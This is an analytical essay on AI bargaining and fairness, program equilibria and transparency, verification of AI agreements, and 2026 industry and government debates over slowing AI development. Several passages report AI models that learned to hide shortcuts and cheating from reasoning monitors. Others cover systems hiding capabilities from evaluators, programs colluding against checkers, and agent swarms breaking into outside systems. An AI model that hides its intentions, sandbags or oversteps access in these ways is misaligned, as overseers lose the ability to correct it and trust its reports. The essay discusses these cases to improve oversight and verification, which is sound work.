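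The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Telling a system to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

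The participants were colleagues trading small items with money they had been given, and prices could differ more in a market where companies try to exploit each other's AI systems. The result is still a problem for Krier's suggestion that governments provide basic AI agents to people who can't afford their own. Someone with a basic agent may keep losing a little to people with better ones while thinking every deal is fair. A rule that both sides must use equally capable negotiators would protect that person better than their own judgment of the terms.

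Choosing a negotiator can itself lead to a bargaining failure. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* in which two owners each choose a cheap model and get 3.90. They would get 3.91 and 4.23 if both chose expensive models and neither used a tool to look up market prices. Each owner gains by switching to a cheap model whatever the other does, just as each company gains by dropping human review.

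They propose that the platform where the systems meet should influence which models the owners choose. Using recorded negotiations between 13 language models, they calculated which models two self-interested owners would pick. The owners' total gain rose by about 11% if the platform allowed only certain Google Gemini models, and by about 30% if it recommended pairs of models and gave the owners vouchers for following its advice. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the owners' original gain.

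Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a higher total may still leave one owner worse off. They suggest that platforms could be required to leave nobody worse off. Owners would also need to trust the platform, which might sell some of the models it recommends.

### What fairness offers a party without leverage

The Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and a rule of equal gains all divide only the gains from a deal. They give people nothing if an AI system can produce 100 units alone and people can neither add to this nor reduce it. Singh and colleagues' guarantee that nobody gets less than they would without a deal doesn't help people who would get nothing without one.

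People could argue for a different starting point. In the earlier example of a deal over water, the village harvested 20 tonnes more than it would have without the deal, but 40 tonnes less than before the company arrived. Much of the argument about whether such a deal is fair is about which comparison to make, and the Nash solution takes the starting point as given.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should act on agreements that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions. It suggests the Nash solution as one way to define such an agreement. An AI system that has no time to work out that agreement could use a simpler method, such as giving everyone's welfare equal weight.

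For people without leverage, the simpler method of giving everyone's welfare equal weight could be far better than the ideal agreement, the Nash solution. Suppose these people will die without 15 of the AI system's 100 units. The Nash solution gives them none. A system that gave their welfare equal weight would give them the 15 units, as long as their survival was worth more than what it could do with those units. Levine and colleagues treat equal weight as an approximation to the ideal agreement, but here the two give very different results. Developers who wanted AI systems to protect people would have to choose between them, which would amount to deciding how aligned the systems should be.

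In the Osaka experiment, people offered the weaker player about 40 points when 16 should have been enough, and GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. These offers may not reflect a concern for fairness. The weaker player could refuse, and both sides would then lose points, so a selfish player might also have offered 40 to avoid a refusal. Researchers could learn more by letting AI systems divide money with people who cannot refuse.

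Fairness may be most useful to people in their dealings with each other, while they still have something to withhold. Mohseni's two chip-making countries each end up with 40 because they undercut each other when they sell to AI systems. Suppose they could get 140 between them by selling together. One country has two thirds of the factories and demands two thirds of the money, about 93. The other wants an equal split, which is 70 each. Their demands add up to 163, so they may fail to agree and go back to 40 each, although even a third of the money, about 47, would have been better for either of them.

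## Whether transparency makes agreements hold

Parties that accept the same rule for sharing gains can still fail to reach a deal, because the rule depends on facts about each party that the other doesn't know. If they reach one, each has to trust the other to keep it. Transparency could help with both problems, but it can also expose a party to pressure it would otherwise avoid.

### What secrecy costs

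In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Each valuation is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. They proved that if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them, no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen.

If the buyer and seller traded whenever the buyer's value was above the seller's cost, they would gain $16.67 on average, counting cases without a trade as zero. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, so their average gain is $14.06, or about 84% of $16.67.

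One procedure that can achieve this is for both to write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. The buyer has a reason to write less than the item is worth to them, because a lower price means paying less if they trade, and the seller has a similar reason to write more than the item costs them. Suppose the item is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. If each writes the price that serves them best, the buyer writes about $48 and the seller about $52, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $20 in total. If the item were worth $80 to the buyer, the buyer would write about $62, and they would trade at about $57.

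In one standard model of bargaining, a buyer and seller who keep their valuations secret miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Secrecy can do much more harm when the alternative to a deal is a war or a race to deploy AI.

### Two programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described how two programs could make a promise that neither side gains by breaking. Suppose the two companies that are deciding whether to keep human review each leave the choice to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Both companies submit the following program:

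1. Compare the other program's code with this program's code.
2. If the two are identical, keep human review.
3. If they differ in any way, drop it.

The codes match, so both companies keep review and get 8 each. If company A instead submits a program that always drops review, B's program finds a difference and drops review too. A then gets 5, not the 10 it would get if B kept review. If A submits a program that always keeps review, B's program again finds a difference and drops review, and A gets only 3. Neither company could get more than 8 by changing only its own program. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

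Ordinarily, A gains by dropping review because B has to choose without knowing what A will do. When B can read A's program, A cannot change that program without also changing what B does. But two programs that always drop review are also an equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The promise lasts only as long as A's company runs the program that B read.

Exact matching is fragile. If one company's engineers rename a variable or add a blank line, both programs drop review, even though neither company meant to cheat. Programs written separately would almost never match.

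### Cooperation by proof

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes programs that reason about what the other program will do, however its code is written. One such program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will keep review when the two meet. If it finds a proof, it keeps review, and otherwise it drops review. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, nobody can trick this program into keeping review while the other program drops it.

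Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two such programs will both keep review if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem says that if one can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the statement itself has a proof.

If the statement "both programs keep review" had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and keep review, which would make the statement true. This satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem, so the proof exists, and both programs find it and keep review.

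Such programs can be hard to predict. Suppose the cautious program just described meets a trusting one, which keeps review unless it can prove that the other will drop it. Critch and his co-authors left open what would happen. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that the cautious program drops review and the trusting one keeps it, however long the two are allowed to search for proofs. Swapping "keep" and "drop" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The cautious program never keeps review when the other drops it, so the trusting one must be the one that keeps it. The cautious company then gets a payoff of 10 and the trusting one gets 3.

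A program can also be trustworthy without being able to show it. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that would keep review when it met the cautious program, but only because its own search would fail. Proving that a search will fail may take longer than running it. Whether the cautious program could find the proof in time depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. One simple program keeps review unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another, but after about 100 levels on average, one of them keeps review unconditionally and all the levels above copy it. A company that always dropped review would gain slightly against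 this program, averaging 5.05 instead of 5, because the program would still keep review 1% of the time.

### How much they need to see

Companies are unlikely to show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs only partial information about which program they were facing. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to the other being one it was designed to cooperate with.

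When the programs required 80% confidence, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. In one version of the experiment, no stable outcome involved any cooperation when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed to have only 14% of the uncertainty removed, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

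These percentages apply only to the eight programs, but Duclaux and colleagues also proved more generally that transparency does not change the stable outcomes if each party can change what its program does without changing what the other party sees. A company could publish thousands of pages about its AI system and still gain no trust if it could have published the same pages about a system that cheats.

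Their paper treats cooperation between AI systems as a danger because it is mainly about systems that collude against the people checking them. The programs would work just as well for that kind of collusion.

### Language models that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can tell from code how a program will behave. They used 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings. Newer models would probably do better.

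Even a reader that makes this many mistakes could be useful. Suppose each of the two companies keeps review if its AI system judges that the other company will, and each system is wrong 12% of the time. Two honest companies then average 7.64 each, while a company that always drops review averages 5.60 against an honest one. In this example, a company does better by being honest as long as the systems are wrong less than 37.5% of the time. But the calculation assumes that mistakes are random, and a dishonest company would try to write code that other systems misread.

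In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, the model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Only the copies instructed to deceive often wrote code meant to mislead, and they did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulations based on the results, both cooperative and deceptive populations could last in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game about collecting coins, copies told only to maximise their own score displaced both. The programs examined each other's code mostly in the first round. After that, the model relied more on its opponent's past behaviour, so a track record seems to have partly replaced transparency.

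In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested nine strategies written in plain English. One player reads the other's strategy and decides whether to split a sum equally or keep all of it. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 applied the strategies to one another. A strategy of sharing only with players that would share in return scored highest. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

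Two of the strategies were designed to protect cooperation but did not share with each other. One punished players who were generous to everyone, because their generosity rewards selfish players. The other punished anyone who would take advantage of a generous player. The conflict came from their different standards rather than a misunderstanding, so more transparency would not have helped. Stastny and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between simpler systems.

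In all these experiments, one side reads the text that determines the other side's behaviour. A company can publish the instructions it gives its AI system, but the system may not follow them, because its behaviour also depends on billions of numbers set in training.

### Before and after commitments are known

Tennenholtz's two companies choose their programs at the same time. In practice one party may commit first, and the other may or may not find out in time to respond. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how this could affect two AI systems, Alice and Bob, bargaining over a resource.

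He divides the process at the first moment when Alice and Bob each know which program the other has committed to. Before then, each can commit to limits on its own behaviour, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by finding better ways to make its promises verifiable. Afterwards, the programs state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If not, each carries out its stated response, which may be to walk away or start a conflict.

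Commitments can be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Alice gets everything if Bob's program always gives in. She gets half if Bob uses a copy of her program, because neither copy can prove that the other would give in. She fights if Bob's program is committed to taking 70%.

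A party can have good reason to refuse information about the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of computing power, and a fight would leave both with nothing. If Bob commits to demanding 70 and Alice finds out, she does best to accept 30. She would rather use a conditional program, but she cannot yet prove that she will stick to it. So she closes the channel through which she would learn of his commitment. Bob's early commitment can then no longer influence her, and if he expects her to demand 50, he does better by demanding 50 himself. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and if each then commits to demanding 70, they fight and both get nothing.

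DiGiovanni later added that a program could respond to whether the other party had checked it before committing. Alice could then offer Bob good terms only if he had checked her program first, which would give him a reason to keep his channel open.

Other proposals are meant to limit the loss when the parties' demands conflict. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader suggested commitments to destroy only part of what an overly greedy party takes. If both sides demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the resource instead of all of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies for AI systems that are sufficiently transparent to each other. If both sides adopt them, each gets at least as much as it would from the possible deal it likes least. For example, if the possible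 deals were splits of 60–40 and 40–60, neither side would get less than 40.

DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. He expects that dropping these assumptions would not greatly change which methods of avoiding conflict look best. That may be true of future AI systems that can prove what they will do. But companies and states today mostly have no way to make such commitments believable, so they face that problem first.

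### What openness gives away

A party that reveals everything reveals the worst deal it would accept. In the earlier example, the buyer valued the item at $60 and the seller's cost was $40. If they split the gain equally, they would trade at $50 and each would gain $10. If the buyer knew the seller's cost but the seller did not know the buyer's value, the buyer could offer $41 and refuse to go higher. The trade would still happen, but the seller would gain only $1.

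Transparency can also invite threats. A program that gives in to threats is safer if nobody can read it. Alice's conditional program takes everything if it can prove that its opponent would give in, but settles for half if it can't tell. An AI system that bargains for an ordinary person might therefore do worse if a company's system could inspect it, especially if its developer had trained it to avoid conflict.

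Selective honesty can also influence someone. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example with a cautious player who always picks the option with the best worst case. The other player truthfully promises to avoid one of the outcomes the cautious player fears. The cautious player then makes a different choice, which raises the other player's payoff from 2 to 3. The automated organisations in the last version of Critch's Production Web use selective leaks in a similar way.

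Even so, a party need not keep everything secret. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), under certain assumptions, a party that chooses which evidence to show can do almost as well as it would if it could design in advance exactly what the other side learns. For example, someone buying insurance might show the insurer a favourable genetic test. But showing some evidence unavoidably reveals other information.

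### Disclosure with conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war. One country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find the weakest point in its defences.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the disputed territory is worth 100 and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 10. The second country has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, so war is worth an average of 60 to it if strong and 10 if weak. The first country thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the army is strong, so it offers 10, the least a weak country would accept. If the army is in fact strong, the second country refuses and they fight. The war is then worth an average of 60 to the second country and 20 to the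 first, but both would have been better off if the second country had taken 70 and the first 30 without fighting.

If the strong country let the inspectors in, the first country would need to offer it only 60. The first country could also attack the weak point, which would take another 15 from the strong country and leave it with 45. The strong country therefore prefers to fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose information only on certain conditions. The second country's program reveals its army only if the first country's program commits to the 70–30 split and to leaving the weak point alone. The first country's program agrees to these terms only if the second proves that its army is strong. If either program detects that the other country is running a different program, it reveals nothing and punishes that country.

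They prove that such programs make possible every efficient outcome in which each party expects to do at least as well as it would if the others were punishing it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller could therefore make every worthwhile trade and capture the whole gain instead of 84%. The proof does not determine which efficient outcome they reach, so the buyer and seller could still disagree about the price.

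In practice, disclosure is difficult because a party has to show that the program it has disclosed controls its behaviour, and its code may contain private information it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems could put copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other's full code but report only what the programs had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

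Systems that different companies train separately may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers plan for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the related objection that it may be impractical to make parties reveal their strategies or source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet.

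### What inspectors can check today

For now, states that want to limit AI have to rely on inspections and measurements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways to check compliance with three kinds of policy. They concluded that many of the best technical methods do not work yet, but that better access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. If they are right, political will currently matters more than missing technology, because states have to be willing to let inspectors in.

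*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six layers of checks. Some would use security features built into AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others would depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The report discusses how to combine the checks so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones. If each of six independent checks had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 88% of the time, but if a single trick could defeat all six, they would be no better than one.

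Some promises are much easier to check than others. In the case of the two developers that wanted to halve the number of chips they use for training, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but it would be harder to tell what the chips were doing. The larger developer might promise to train on 150,000 chips and use its other 150,000 to serve customers, then secretly switch some of those back to training.

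A device that monitored the chips closely enough to notice the switch might also expose the design of the developer's models. The developer would then have the same reason to refuse inspection as the country with the weak point. A device that reported only whether training was within the limit would reveal much less, but the developer would have to trust that it sent out nothing more, and its competitor would have to trust that the developer hadn't tampered with it.

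Chip counts also reveal little about what an AI system can do or is trying to do. Tests of ability can fail if systems hide what they can do, as Mohseni's model predicts, and even evaluators inside a company have to judge a system partly by what it chooses to show them.

### When a system's reasoning is the evidence

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Inspectors could read this text to check whether a system was keeping an agreement, such as a promise not to skip safety checks to save time. The text is some of the most direct evidence available today about what a system is trying to do, but developers can easily make it unreliable.

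*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved much more than it had. Google gave the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

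In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. An agreement could undermine its own checks in the same way. If regulators fined a company whenever its model's reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, the company could avoid fines by training the model to hide it. Regulators would do better to ban such training and treat a model's admissions as a reason to investigate, without an automatic fine. To enforce the ban, they would need access to the company's training records as well as the finished model.

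Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether human review was working. They could easily check whether people at the two companies still approved the AI systems' decisions, because each approval would leave a record. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the obviously dangerous commands they saw. A company could keep perfect records and meet the agreement's written terms while its reviewers stopped almost nothing. Inspectors would learn more by secretly inserting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewers refused.

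## Whether AI companies and governments will agree to slow down

Inspectors can check compliance with a limit only after someone has agreed to it. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. The next three months were a test of whether competitors could reach the kind of bargain Critch had called for.

People inside these companies had already described the problem much as he did. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

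### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

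Amodei thought that earlier calls for a slowdown, in 2023, had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how models are trained as well as the finished models.
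- **Coordination among companies in democracies.** The companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Outsiders can count a company's chips or test a model it has released, but they can't easily tell whether staff spent an extra month on safety work. An evaluator inside the company can, and would also see its training records.

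### The replies from competitors and the White House

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access they have at Anthropic, which includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right."

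In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that AI companies could form anything like the oil exporters' cartel, because tech executives are so competitive. Hoffman reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join a pact. One company that stays out can put the rest at a serious disadvantage. If five companies worked at half speed for a year and a sixth carried on as before, the sixth would gain six months on all of them. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

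The US government did not want a slowdown either. In *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026), President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September at an event hosted by Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while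 Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord shows that all the main American competitors, including Meta, can agree on something. But Basu summarises its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, so signing did not require any of them to slow down. On the day of the signing, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Such warnings might have been harder to ignore if evaluators had the right to publish their findings.

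### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law lets any company slow down by itself, but it restricts agreements between competitors to do so. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

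On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers nationwide. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains their argument in the case, Buist v. Anthropic. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, applies only if there was an agreement. Plaintiffs often try to prove one with leaked emails or witnesses, but these four rely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other leaders' approving replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark as confirmation.

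The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei would not have asked for permission unless he knew that the companies would be coordinating, and that going ahead without it shows intent. They say subscribers will get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, but they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

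The weak point in this argument is that praising a slowdown doesn't commit a company to one. Altman's first reply committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, but none of the public statements set a limit on the speed of AI development. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without agreeing on such a limit.

Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case could make bargaining harder. Companies now have to worry that someone will quote their requests for permission in court, so they may stop asking. The law also discourages conditional promises. A company that keeps human review whatever its competitors do is safe from an antitrust lawsuit, but if two companies each keep it only as long as the other does, plaintiffs could call this an agreement in restraint of trade.

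Antitrust law is little help against the automated companies in Critch's Production Web scenario because consumers are doing well. In Buist v. Anthropic, consumers are suing because they expect a slowdown to leave them worse off. Both situations follow from judging companies mainly by what their customers gain or lose.

### Whether the companies should get an exemption

Congress seems unlikely to grant the companies' request soon. Huamani quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, but they also suggest ways to organise safety talks.

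The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust specialists' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. Several thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a disguised cartel. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another feared Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. At least one was open to an exemption, and one wanted the government to regulate AI directly because the companies' incentives were not good enough. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own experts, so their answers don't measure opinion in the profession.

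One expert objected to agencies or courts weighing safety against lost competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about professional engineers. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence. Courts could also reject the defence of AI companies that justified a slowdown only by saying that competition was dangerous.

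Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently plans to challenge an arrangement they describe. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government but would not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. An American waiver would also not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and has since written a soft safe harbour only for sustainability standards.

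Agreements on testing methods, security and incident reporting probably carry the least legal risk for now, since they don't directly limit how fast anyone improves a product. An agreement on speed would more directly reduce the pressure that Critch worries about, but it carries the greatest legal risk.

### Who would check the companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He thinks AI evaluators would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

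Karpf's argument is partly about pay. He says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's employees, he says, the money may come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He also cites a critic who argues that METR is understaffed and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

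These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary evaluators, but weaker reasons to do without them while there is no law. An evaluator who can publish could at least embarrass a company that broke a promise, and if the evaluator lost access, that would warn others. But a company could still avoid trouble by choosing evaluators who wanted to be invited back. Competitors would have more reason to trust evaluators selected and paid by someone other than the company.

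Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which would want rivals to adopt practices it already has. The proposals could still be good, but agreement is harder because a competitor that sees a safety standard as an attempt to slow it down has a reason to refuse.

### What Anthropic did without an agreement

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken several steps that slowed it down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had paused some model launches and delayed pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. It delayed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft, and to improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.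 As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

The essay in which Amodei announced the delay also proposes a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives five principles for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and discusses the details:

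- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new leading model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every leading company to admit them.
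- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency can extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law also limits how fast the most advanced AI becomes more capable. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

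This partly answers Karpf, since evaluators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying a law instead of a deal with its competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports two further conditions that Amodei attaches: states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws, and a company that obeys the federal law should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

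Amodei hopes that if Anthropic acts first, competitors will follow, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The earlier example of two companies shows when this could work. In that table, each company gains 2 by dropping human review, whatever the other does. Suppose that when only one company keeps review, staff and customers prefer it, which shifts 3 units to it from its competitor. If B drops review, A gets 6 by keeping it and 5 by dropping it. If B keeps review, A gets 8 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. The same is true for B, so both companies keep review without any agreement. If the shift were only 1 unit, both would still drop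 it.

Companies can therefore adopt a safety practice for the sake of a good reputation if the practice costs less than the reputation is worth. Admitting a few evaluators may well meet that condition, and OpenAI promised to do so within a day. A long delay in training costs much more, and at the start of December it was too early to tell whether anyone would copy Anthropic's delay.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's strategy can speed up AI development. Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is ahead, so it has a reason to build more capable AI quickly, which makes its competitors hurry too. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks its influence on safety doesn't justify the faster development.

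### How much time the delay buys

Anthropic has delayed one large training run by six weeks, but it continues research with its existing models. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates from its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who works there, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The waiting periods would do more, because they would apply to one new model after another. Lifland's estimate for the longer period assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

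| Waiting period before a new model can help improve later ones | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also measure only the delay, and six weeks of better security could matter more than a few days of delay if it kept someone from stealing a powerful model.

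Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland could both be right. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest competitor gives up almost half its lead by waiting six weeks, while the rest of the world gets a few more days. Critch thought companies needed a bargain because the disadvantage of waiting falls mainly on the company that waits, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

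Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models when they become too capable. Mohseni's warning that capable systems may hide their abilities supports this preference.

### Whether the United States and China could make a deal

Amodei's third step, global coordination, may matter most. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is not nearly that far ahead of China. For example, if safety researchers needed five years and the American lead was nine months, the United States could gain at most 15% of the time they needed by slowing down alone before China caught up.

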